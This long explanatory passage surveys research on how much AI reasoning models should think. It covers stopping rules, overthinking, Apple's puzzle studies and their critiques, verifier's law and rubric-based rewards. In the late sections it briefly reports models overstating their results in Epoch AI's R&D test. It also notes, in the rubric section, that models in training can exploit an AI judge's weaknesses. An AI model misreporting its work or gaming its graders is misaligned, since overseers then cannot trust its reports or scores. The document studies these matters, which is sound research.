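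TERMINATOR shortened traces by 14% to 55% on average across four sets of problems in maths, programming and science. On MATH-500 problems, it cut Qwen3-8B's average response time from 32.7 seconds to 14.1, even though running the classifier slowed token generation by about a tenth. It worked less well on unfamiliar material. A version trained only on programming problems shortened traces by only 4% on GPQA science questions.

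The method in *SABER* (Cheng, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) requires no training. Each time the model writes "Wait", a program makes two copies of the trace so far. It adds a request to summarise and answer to one copy, and a claim that the previous reasoning was incorrect to the other. It then samples four short answers from each. If the claim doesn't change the answers or the model's confidence much, the program treats the answer as settled and stops.

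The stopping score combines agreement and confidence:

score = α × agreement + (1 − α) × e^(−3 × difference in confidence)

Suppose all four neutral copies answer 11:45, while three of the doubting copies answer 11:45 and one answers 11:55. Agreement is the overlap between the two sets of answers, here 3/5 = 0.6. If average confidence is 0.95 in one set and 0.90 in the other, and α is 0.7, the score is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 0.68. This is below the threshold of 0.95 that Cheng and colleagues used for Qwen3 models, so the trace continues. If all eight copies had answered 11:45 with the same confidence, the score would have been about 0.96 and the trace would have ended.

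SABER used 30% to 40% fewer tokens on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and overall accuracy rose slightly on each. The extra samples made up only about 4% of the tokens. The accuracy gains deserve some caution, because Cheng and colleagues chose α separately for different models and problem sets. On OlympiadBench, a set of hard maths problems, Qwen3-8B scored 61.5% with the α they used, compared with 59.0% for full traces. It scored slightly below 59% with each of the other two values they tried.

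The two methods handle wrong answers differently. TERMINATOR detects the model's own final answer, right or wrong, so it can end a mistaken trace early and save tokens without improving the result. SABER checks for stability, and Cheng and colleagues found that traces heading for wrong answers tended to stay unstable to the end. SABER's rule would therefore let many of these traces continue, which is the waste that Wang and colleagues' lower threshold is meant to prevent.

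The choice between them also depends on access. TERMINATOR needs the model's activations, and SABER needs the raw trace and its token probabilities. Customers of Claude, GPT or Gemini models get none of these, so they must rely on effort levels and caps. The provider, or anyone running an open-weight model, can add a stopping rule.

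## When does more thinking help, and when does it hurt?

A developer who sets an effort level or writes a stopping rule is guessing what further reasoning will be worth. Marginal utility measures that worth. It is the change in accuracy when a model gets one more block of Δ tokens:

marginal utility at *t* = accuracy with *t* + Δ tokens − accuracy with *t* tokens

A positive value means the extra block helps on average, while a negative value is one form of overthinking, in which longer reasoning changes more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

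*When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) measured the marginal utility of more thinking in blocks of 500 tokens, from 500 to 16,000. It tested two open models with 32 billion parameters each: a version of DeepSeek-R1, and s1, which introduced budget forcing. The main test was the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025.

| Token budget | R1-32B | s1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2% | 24.8% |
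| 2,000 | 37.8% | 33.2% |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | 41.8% |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 47.1% |
| 12,000 | 55.8% | 47.6% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | 45.8% |

R1-32B's accuracy rose by almost 26 points between 500 and 8,000 tokens. It rose by another 2 points over the next 4,000 tokens, then fell by about 1 point over the last 4,000. On the GPQA-Diamond science questions, its accuracy peaked at around 10,000 tokens.

Zhou and colleagues also counted how often answers changed from one token budget to the next. On the AIME problems, changes from right to wrong began to outnumber changes from wrong to right near 7,000 tokens for R1-32B and near 5,000 for s1-32B. On MATH-500, which grades its problems by difficulty from 1 to 5, this crossover came at about 2,000 tokens for levels 1 and 2 and about 8,000 for level 5. The repair-and-spoil formula predicts that the crossover comes later for harder problems.

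The exact crossover at 7,000 tokens is doubtful, though, because the published counts contradict the accuracies. From 8,000 tokens onwards, the published counts are 43 changes to a right answer and 61 to a wrong one. A net loss of 18 right answers on 60 problems would lower accuracy by 30 points, yet accuracy rose by about 1. The drop at the end of the table is also only 0.9 points, or about half a problem out of 60. The flattening of the curve is more believable than the exact crossover.

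Zhou and colleagues used budget forcing, which makes a model continue when it would otherwise have stopped. A model that has already finished and checked a solution must then write something else, and it may well produce an unfounded doubt. This differs from a model that continues on its own because it hasn't found an answer yet.

### Long traces go with hard problems

To check that forcing hadn't caused the decline, Zhou and colleagues let R1-32B stop on its own on 560 problems from AIME and MATH-500. It answered 71.9% of problems correctly when its trace was under 4,000 tokens and 44.7% when the trace was over 12,000. They take this as support for overthinking, but they also report that the long traces came mostly from harder problems. If a model writes more on harder problems, its long traces will be less accurate even if every extra token helps.

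An invented example shows how. Suppose a model answers 100 easy problems and 100 hard ones, and longer traces are more accurate in both groups:

| Problems | Short traces | Long traces |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 72 of 80 right (90%) | 19 of 20 right (95%) |
| Hard | 6 of 20 right (30%) | 36 of 80 right (45%) |
| All | 78 of 100 right (78%) | 55 of 100 right (55%) |

Anyone who saw only the bottom row would conclude that long thinking costs 23 points.

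A sound test of whether more thinking helps uses the same model on the same problems. If the model chooses how long to think, a long trace may result from an early mistake that it used thousands of tokens trying to correct. The experimenter therefore has to set the length, preferably through an effort level that the model learned in training. The output limit must leave room for an answer at every setting, or the test will measure the effect of the limit. The test should also compare longer thinking with using the same number of tokens for several independent attempts and a vote, which often helped small models more than self-critique did.

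### When the trace crowds out the answer

*The Coupling Tax* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of a tight limit on output length. The researchers ran Qwen3-8B on the same problems with thinking switched on and off. In both modes, a single limit covered everything the model wrote, including the trace and the answer.

| Problems | Cap in tokens | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
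| GSM8K | 256 | 87.5% | 18.0% |
| GSM8K | 512 | 93.1% | 56.9% |
| MATH-500 | 2,048 | 68.4% | 54.8% |
| MATH-500 | 4,096 | 68.6% | 71.0% |

With thinking off, the model needed only about 150 tokens for a GSM8K problem. With thinking on, it ran into the 256-token cap 98.6% of the time. Nie and colleagues split the accuracy of the thinking mode into two parts:

accuracy = *F* × (accuracy of finished traces) + (1 − *F*) × (accuracy of cut traces)

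Here *F* is the share of traces that finish within the cap. At 512 tokens, 37.4% of traces finished, and 99.0% of those were right. Of the traces that were cut off, 31.8% were right, because the grader could often pick a number out of the unfinished text. Overall accuracy was therefore 0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8%, or 56.9%. The 99.0% figure makes thinking look somewhat more accurate than it is, since traces that finish early tend to be for easy problems.

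Larger models lost more accuracy with thinking on. With a 512-token limit, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 95.5% with thinking off and 18.4% with it on, because it wrote longer traces and finished fewer than 1% of them. At 4,096 tokens, it still scored about 10 points lower with thinking on.

The cap causes the loss, so setting aside separate tokens for the answer recovers some of it. Nie and colleagues had the model try each problem without thinking first. If that attempt ran out of tokens, they let the model think, then gave any unfinished trace back to the same model, with thinking off, to extract an answer. This method scored 74.0% on MATH-500 with up to 4,096 tokens for thinking, and a version with more tokens for the answer scored 78.8%. Voting among five answers written without thinking scored 76.6% with about the same number of generated tokens, so most of that improvement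 did not require a reasoning trace.

### Apple's puzzles

A much more public dispute concerned what happens when a problem gets harder and the model has plenty of room to reason. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, published in June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable size. They chose puzzles partly because models may have seen the answers to well-known maths tests during training.

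In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of *n* disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In Checker Jumping, red and blue pieces swap sides along a line. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless the actor's own agent is there. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks. A simulator checked every move.

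The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. They took 25 samples at each size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens. The results fell into three ranges:

- **Small puzzles:** the versions without thinking did as well or better, and used fewer tokens.
- **Medium puzzles:** the thinking versions pulled ahead.
- **Large puzzles:** both versions fell to zero.

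The reasoning traces showed a similar pattern. On small puzzles, Claude often found the correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. On medium puzzles, it usually found the correct solution late, and on large puzzles it never found one.

Two further results attracted the most attention. First, as puzzles grew, models wrote longer traces up to a point, then shorter ones as accuracy approached zero, although they were well below the token limit. Traces shortened most in OpenAI's o3-mini and least in Claude. Second, when the prompt for the Tower of Hanoi spelled out the algorithm and the model only had to carry it out, accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle size as without it.

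*A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, a sceptical essay in Communications of the ACM, pointed out that Herbert Simon solved the Tower of Hanoi with AI in 1957 and that first-semester students solve it routinely. It conceded that many people also make mistakes with eight disks, but argued that such mistakes are why we invented computers.

### Limits, impossible puzzles and slips

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply that Lawsen credits mostly to Anthropic's Claude Opus, makes three main objections. First, the answer can be too long. At about 10 tokens per move, Tower of Hanoi with 13 disks takes some 82,000 tokens, and one model's output stopped partway with a note that this was to avoid making the answer too long. Second, River Crossing with six or more pairs and a boat for three has no solution, so models scored zero on puzzles that can't be solved. Third, when Lawsen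 asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models usually got it right in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials.

The objection about impossible puzzles was correct. In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases, along with Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks. They kept their conclusion because the models had begun to fail well before either problem arose. Lawsen also acknowledges that most collapses came before nine disks, far below the token limit, and suggests the models stopped before they had to. Stopping early doesn't explain the mistakes in the moves they did write. In eight-disk puzzles, which need 255 moves, the first wrong move typically came around move 40.

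The program test also changes the question. The Hanoi algorithm is in many textbooks, so a model can reproduce it without being able to follow it for hundreds of moves. But that supports the diagnosis that models make mistakes while carrying out a procedure they can state, which is narrower than a failure to reason.

Slips alone can produce something that looks like a collapse. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, independently, its chance of a perfect solution is 0.99 to the power of the number of moves:

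| Disks | Moves | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% |

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that a constant error rate fits real models poorly, and proposed that small errors in attention build up over a long task until they cross a threshold. In a simple case, their formula reduces to:

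accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²))

Here *c* is the length of the task and *r* is a noise rate. With *r* = 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200, so a model that looks reliable on short tasks can quickly become unreliable as they get longer, without any change in how it works. In tests with about 200,000 prompts across eight repetitive tasks, the formula fitted most tasks well but failed completely on one.

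*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested execution alone by giving models both the plan and the facts. Each model received a list of words with a number for each, and had to look up words one after another and keep a running total of their numbers. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four steps in one turn. Among the models that used written reasoning, R1 completed more than 100 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 completed 432, and GPT-5 completed over 2,100. On this kind of task, models need thinking to carry out many steps in one turn. Non-thinking models also made more mistakes once their earlier mistakes were in the text, and thinking removed that effect.

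These accounts explain the fall in accuracy better than the fall in effort, since mistakes alone shouldn't make a model's trace shorter. Nobody has settled why the traces shrank, but part of the reason could be that models stop early to avoid a long answer.

### How later models do

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) reran two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time to avoid long answers, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks, so answer length can't have been the only cause. On River Crossing, once they used only solvable cases, the model solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of crossings work. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty.

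The limit has moved since then. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on nine kinds of puzzle at increasing levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro solved logic problems up to level 6, while most of the others failed from level 3. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 could still solve the Tower of Hanoi at level 4. But every model failed on some puzzles, and even GPT-5 Pro solved Sudoku only at the easiest level. The paper uses "collapse" for answers that were incomplete or that the researchers' program couldn't read, so formatting and output limits may account for some failures. It tested no model as recent as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

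*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found no fall in effort. Gemini 2.5 and 3.0 Pro succeeded on Blocks World tasks, and their thinking tokens rose in proportion to the complexity of the plan. Their token use could still fall on puzzles they can't solve.

Splitting a task into single steps can let models solve much longer problems. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a perfect run on the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The method asks for one move at a time and chooses each by vote. Too much thinking can still cause errors on a single move. In one trace, the only legal move that leaves disk 1, the smallest, in place is to put disk 3 on disk 8. The model wrongly decides that disk 2, which lies under disk 1, can also move. It then goes back and forth over which move the rules require, at one point writing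 "Wait" and questioning whether it has read the stacks upside down.

### Tasks on which longer reasoning does worse

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema and colleagues looked for tasks on which accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer. One type adds irrelevant detail to a trivial counting question. For example, the model is told that it has an apple and an orange, and that there is a 61% probability that they are particular varieties, and is then asked how many fruits it has. With longer reasoning, Claude models increasingly tried to use the irrelevant number. OpenAI's reasoning models were less distracted, but when a question resembled a famous problem, they tended to apply that problem's solution even though the question was different.

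In another task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. With longer reasoning, some models relied less on hours of study, a sensible predictor, and more on features that predicted little. Giving them worked examples largely corrected this. Models also became less accurate with longer reasoning on logic puzzles with many interlocking clues.

Gema and colleagues studied reasoning length in two ways. They asked models for more or less reasoning, and they also let models reason without length instructions and ranked several responses to the same question by length. This ranking avoids comparing easy questions with hard ones, although a long response can still be a symptom of confusion. They built their tasks to provoke failure, so the results show that longer reasoning can hurt, but not how often it does in ordinary use.

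The later declines have different causes. Zhou and colleagues measured small declines after models were forced to continue reasoning. The declines that Nie and colleagues measured came mostly from traces that hit the length limit. In Gema and colleagues' tasks, the extra text gives the model more chances to use information it should ignore.

### Why effort curves still rise

Developers sell higher effort because it raises scores on hard problems. When OpenAI announced o1, it published a graph showing that accuracy on AIME rose steadily as the model used more computation on each problem. The graph's horizontal axis is logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplies the computation, and a steady rise can still mean steeply diminishing returns.

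If each doubling of the trace adds 5 points, going from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens adds 2.5 points per 500-token block. Going from 16,000 to 32,000 also adds 5 points, but only about 0.16 per block. The curve looks like a straight line on a logarithmic token axis, even though the gain per block has fallen by a factor of 16. Those 5 points may be worth the price to a customer with one hard and valuable problem, but they rarely are for thousands of easy requests, which may not gain 5 points at all.

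Whether more thinking helps depends as much on the problems as on the axis along which thinking is scaled. On hard benchmarks, models have many errors to fix. The results showing overthinking come largely from tests that use easy problems, tight token limits, questions designed to distract, or models forced to keep thinking. Even Zhou and colleagues' models nearly doubled their AIME scores before more thinking began to lower them.

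An effort curve also doesn't isolate the effect of the reasoning trace, because the effort setting changes an agent's actions too, and the highest setting can work differently from the others. Raschka notes that GPT-5.6 Sol's "Ultra" setting uses about as much effort as "Max" but divides the work among four subagents to finish sooner, and he expects the two to score about the same.

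## Why do tasks with a checkable answer gain most?

Extra thinking has raised scores most on tests such as AIME, where a program can compare the model's answer with a known solution, and much less on tasks that have no known solution. *R2-Write* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three pairs of models, each with one version that thinks and one that doesn't, on two sets of writing tasks and two sets of maths problems. The table gives the scores without thinking, then with it.

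| Benchmark | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek (V3.1, then R1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WritingBench | 78.2, 79.1 | 71.2, 71.8 | 78.8, 79.0 |
| HelloBench (writing) | 79.8, 80.4 | 71.9, 72.2 | 77.4, 78.0 |
| MATH-500 | 88.2, 97.5 | 86.8, 96.4 | 92.2, 98.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 24.6, 73.9 | 20.9, 67.3 | 43.9, 87.5 |

Every AIME score rose by more than 40 points, while no writing score rose by as much as one. Only the Qwen3-8B column compares the same weights with thinking on and off, but the other two pairs gave similar results. Checking and backtracking were used heavily in the maths traces but were almost absent from the writing traces, which consisted mostly of setting subgoals.

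A check could produce this gap in three ways. During training, it provides the reward for RLVR with very little effort. While a system is answering, it can use a check to retry after a failure or keep the attempt that passes, without changing the model's weights. A check also makes progress easier to measure. Models might have improved at tasks that are hard to check, such as editing, without any benchmark recording it.

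Tasks that provide a training reward often also allow selection among answers, but Yegon Kim points out in the blog post *rethinking verifiability* that some don't. A coding task that includes its own tests can be checked while the model works on it, but competition maths can be checked only with the answer key, which the model doesn't have during the exam. The AIME gains in the table therefore can't come from trying answers until one matches. At most, the model can check its own work, for example by substituting a solution back into an equation.

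### Verifier's law

Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) turned the training explanation into a rule of thumb. It starts from the fact that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a while to solve but seconds to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it. Preparation can make checking easier. With an answer key, anyone can grade a competition problem, and with good test cases, people can check code without reading it.

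According to verifier's law, the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei calls this relation "proportional" and predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He gives five conditions that make a task easy to verify, and his example of a task that meets all five is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length 1. He also gives an example that is hard to verify, proposing a new diet such as eating only bison and broccoli. The table applies the conditions to both tasks. Wei says only that testing the diet would take years, so the rest of that column extends his example.

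| Condition | Packing hexagons | Proposing a diet |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees what a good solution is | Smaller is better | People may value weight, health and enjoyment differently |
| A check takes seconds | A computer measures the packing | A trial takes years |
| Many checks can run at once | Yes | Each trial needs its own volunteers |
| The check tracks real quality closely | The measurement is exact | People differ, and some cheat on the diet |
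| It is easy to rank solutions | By size | Only after the trials |

Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), gives a similar explanation, based on practice. To practise a task, a model must be able to start over, make many attempts efficiently, and receive a reward for each.

The law is less exact than the word "proportional" suggests, because nobody has a unit for measuring verifiability. Wei's main public example, Google's AlphaEvolve, also fits selection better than training. He describes it as a clever form of guess-and-check. It searches for the best solution to one problem, and that solution doesn't need to be useful for any other.

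Wei's evidence for the law has another weakness. He notes that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far, but he also says that a hard-to-verify benchmark would struggle to become popular. If researchers mostly build tests they can grade, most of the progress they record will be on gradable tasks, whether or not models improve faster on them.

### Some checkable tasks gain almost nothing

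Even before reasoning models, writing out steps helped more on maths than on most other tasks. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers that had prompted models both to answer directly and to write out steps first. The steps raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as finding the shortest path through a graph), 12.3 on maths and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score rose from 56.1 to 56.8.

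Sprague and colleagues then ran 14 models on 20 datasets themselves and found the same pattern. On MMLU, as much as 95% of the total gain came from questions that had an equals sign in their text or in the model's response.

The tasks that gained from written steps were those that algebra, logic or some other agreed formal system could express. A checkable answer wasn't enough, because most of the questions that gained nothing had answer keys too. For example, one commonsense question asks where on a river you could catch water in an upright cup on a sunny day, and a program can grade the answer, a waterfall, as easily as it can grade a sum. Sprague and colleagues also split the formal problems into a planning stage and an execution stage, and found that written steps helped mostly with execution. Results were better still when the model wrote the plan and a conventional solver carried it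 out.

Rewards for long traces didn't create this pattern, because the models were ordinary ones from before o1. The training reward therefore can't be the whole explanation. Maths problems benefit from written steps and also happen to have short answers that are easy to check, so RLVR could start from tasks on which written steps already helped.

Later comparisons show the same pattern. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) compares OpenAI's o3-mini with GPT-4o on difficult general reasoning tasks. It finds the smallest gains on humour, commonsense and cause and effect, and the largest on tasks with many steps or an algorithm to apply. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) summarises another benchmark, in which thinking helped with algorithms, geometry, logic and strategic games but did little or nothing in 72 other domains, many of them involving simple factual questions.

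Factual questions are a useful test because they usually have one right answer. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that thinking for longer didn't reliably help models answer them. Presumably this is because a model can't deduce a date it never learned. Switching thinking on did raise most models' accuracy, especially on questions that combine several facts. But Gemini 2.5 Flash gave more false answers with thinking on, partly because with thinking off it declined to answer more than 58% of the questions.

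Thinking also can't add much where a model is already nearly perfect. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests operations on single characters, such as recognising a palindrome, which a short program can check. Gemma4-31B scored about the same with thinking on and off. When the prompt contained one worked example, Qwen3.6-27B scored worse overall with thinking on than off.

These comparisons probably understate how much written steps contribute, because models usually still write out some steps when thinking is turned off. According to *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025), Qwen3-8B averaged 4,062 tokens per AIME 2024 problem in its no-thinking mode and scored 24%, compared with 11,394 tokens and 63% in its thinking mode.

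### Gains outside maths

Tasks other than maths can gain more than Sprague and colleagues' survey suggests if a model has learned from reasoning traces. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) had one large Qwen3 model answer the same general-purpose prompts with reasoning on and off, then trained small models on one set of outputs or the other. The table shows how many more points the models trained on reasoning traces scored than the others.

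| Questions | 3B model | 7B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, free answer | +12.5 | +14.0 | +8.1 |
| General, multiple choice | +3.6 | +5.2 | +8.1 |
| Maths, free answer | +15.5 | +21.3 | +21.1 |
| Maths, multiple choice | +10.6 | +21.8 | +14.7 |

Maths still gained most, but the general open-ended tasks, reading comprehension and instruction-following, gained 8 to 14 points. Boizard and colleagues call these tasks open-ended because the model writes its own answer instead of picking from a list. Judges still compared each answer with a reference, so the result doesn't extend to tasks without one, such as writing a eulogy. Traces also take a lot of computation. For the same amount, training a larger model on short answers usually worked at least as well.

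The results depended heavily on the training material. When the prompts were all maths, the smallest model trained on traces scored 23.6 points lower on general free-answer questions than its counterpart trained on short answers. At 14B the gap was only 1.6 points. *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (2025) likewise found that fine-tuning on maths solutions alone lowered scores on most general reasoning tasks. Both studies used imitation rather than RLVR, but they give some reason to doubt that skill at checkable tasks transfers to other tasks by itself, at least in small models.

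### A second try at an open-ended task

*Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) tested eight models on a task with clear rules but a huge range of possible answers. The models had to come up with items for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of trick questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known item, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

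The models had to supply four items in each session. In half the sessions they had to invent them, and in the other half they could use existing trick questions that were not already part of the test. An item passed if it was clear, had a tempting wrong answer and only one right answer, needed only simple maths, and didn't copy a known test item. Three AI judges applied these rules, and an item failed if any of them objected.

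Only 23% of the first items passed. The models were then asked to explain each failure, write themselves advice, and replace the failed items. This raised the pass rate to 44%. But 567 of the replacements also failed, 484 of them (85%) in the same way as before.

The 85% is weaker evidence than it looks, because a few kinds of failure were so common that about 75% of the repeats would have matched by chance. The models repeated themselves about 11 points more often than that. The comparison with a plain retry is stronger evidence. Models that tried again without giving themselves advice did about as well as they did with two of the three kinds of advice, and somewhat worse than with the third, an explanation. The five reasoning models and the three others both improved by about 22 points on average.

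In one session, OpenAI's o4-mini chose a riddle about a patch of lily pads that doubles in size every day. It reasoned that the riddle was widely shared and not part of the test, but the riddle is one of the test's standard items. After the riddle failed, the model chose it again with the same justification.

This task had rules that a judge could apply, and the models could state them but didn't reliably apply them while writing. The improvement from 23% to 44% seems to come largely from selection, because the judges kept the items that passed and the models tried again on the rest. The evidence is limited because the study covers a single task and models from 2025 or earlier, and its AI judges agreed only moderately with people (0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

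### Rewards from a rubric

If writing lags for want of a reward, then a workable reward should help. Developers have tried to build one from rubrics. A rubric breaks quality into separate criteria, and an AI judge scores a draft on each. In a simple version, the reward is a weighted average:

reward = sum of (weight × score) / sum of weights

Suppose a rubric for a eulogy gives weight 3 to a specific memory of the dead woman, 2 to her career as a teacher, 2 to avoiding clichés, and 1 to staying under five minutes. A draft that meets every criterion except the one on clichés earns (3 + 2 + 1)/8 = 0.75. Because different drafts will earn different rewards, reinforcement learning can favour the better ones, much as it favours right answers in maths.

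Liu and colleagues used a more elaborate version in *R2-Write*. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote the rubrics, some specific to the request and some about general qualities such as fluency and creativity. A writer model produced a draft, a judge criticised it, and the writer restated the criticism as its own second thoughts, with phrases such as "Wait, I found that". The researchers kept only revisions that raised the judge's score. They trained Qwen3 models to imitate 3,000 of these examples, then used reinforcement learning.

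In the reinforcement learning stage, a judge compared each text with a good reference text and gave 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. A second score covered the self-critique in the trace. A passage of self-critique earned +1 if it found a real problem, proposed a fix that suited the rubric, and led to that fix in the final text. Otherwise it earned −1. The total was:

reward = α × text score + (1 − α) × average self-critique score

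A text that lost to the reference got 0 whatever its trace contained, so the model couldn't earn a reward for good self-critique if the writing was bad. If α were 0.8, a winning text with three useful passages of self-critique and one useless passage would earn 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

Training raised Qwen3-8B's score on WritingBench from 71.8 to 80.7 after imitation and to 83.8 after reinforcement learning, close to GPT-5's 85.9. Without the score for self-critique, it reached 82.2. Thinking alone had added 0.6 points to the same model. These results are good evidence for the training explanation. They also count against the idea that writing only seemed to lag because nobody could measure it, because a benchmark that registered a 12-point gain from training could also have registered a large gain from thinking.

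Part of the 12 points may still reflect AI judges' preferences, since AI judges were used both in training and to score the benchmark. Liu and colleagues also say their method can't verify matters of taste or cultural preference, and the eulogy in the example could earn full marks on its rubric without moving anyone. A judge will miss a false statement if it lacks the relevant facts. A rubric can reward a business plan for including a section on competitors but can't measure whether the business will survive. A model in training can also learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses, which was one of DeepSeek-AI's reasons for giving up on rewards for single steps. In terms of Wei's conditions, a rubric makes drafts quick to check and easy to rank, but its scores match real quality only loosely.

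### The contrast in late 2026

Models have little left to gain on maths with known answers. When Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

AI has also solved problems that had no answer key. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), a post by the LessWrong user djbinder, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months. Counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The simplest version of verifier's law would predict more counterexamples from AI, because they are often quick to check.

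Models have done much less well at judging research ideas. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had models choose the better of two AI safety proposals, for 92 pairs that experts had labelled. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and a third scored below it. A model that guessed on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so the rerun doesn't show that models have become worse at this, but there is no sign of the rapid improvement seen in maths.

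Reasoning models also struggle to invent methods. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to devise a training method that matched a recent human one they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Anyone can check a training method by training a model with it and measuring the result, but each check is slow and expensive. The test is therefore better evidence for Wei's conditions about speed and scale than for a divide between tasks with and without right answers.

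Agents' success rates on OpenAI's own research don't neatly match how checkable the tasks are either. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents finished without help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models, even though engineers can test inference code for speed and correct output.

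### Is the gap growing?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on people and organisations than on what models can do. A widening gap between checkable and open-ended tasks would fit that view, because work that no program can check has to wait for a person to judge it.

Several results point to a gap of this kind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, describes tests by METR, which evaluates AI models. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor said he wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. OpenAI says in *Research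 acceleration* (2026), a September post, that its agents can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but that people still judge which ideas and results to pursue.

But models are also getting better at open-ended work. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's November 2026 launch post for Claude Fable 5.2 reports a score of 41.3% for that model. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's post about its own tests, also reports progress on tasks that are hard to score. METR had rated the best models "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations a year earlier. It now rates newer ones such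 as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", although the staff still found nothing they would use.

Whether the gap is growing depends on which tests one compares. The best scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 and the Remote Labor Index were about 2.5 points apart when the two tests came out in 2025, and they are now 56 points apart. But the best Tier 4 score is almost at the maximum, so this gap will narrow if scores on the Remote Labor Index keep rising. TASTE offers stronger evidence of a widening gap because its scores have not improved while maths scores have risen quickly, though it is a small test with only a few months of history.

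Benchmarks may miss progress that is hard to grade, but they may also make progress on real work look faster than it is. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark-based estimates of the length of research tasks that AI can complete with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's estimates are partly extrapolations, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but OpenAI also reports that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original, more checkable ones.

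To settle the question, researchers would need to give the same open-ended tasks to each new generation of models and have people grade the results to the same standard. METR has started to do something like this, but Matt Putz, who works on its evaluations, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

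## Why does reasoning by analogy carry no guarantee?

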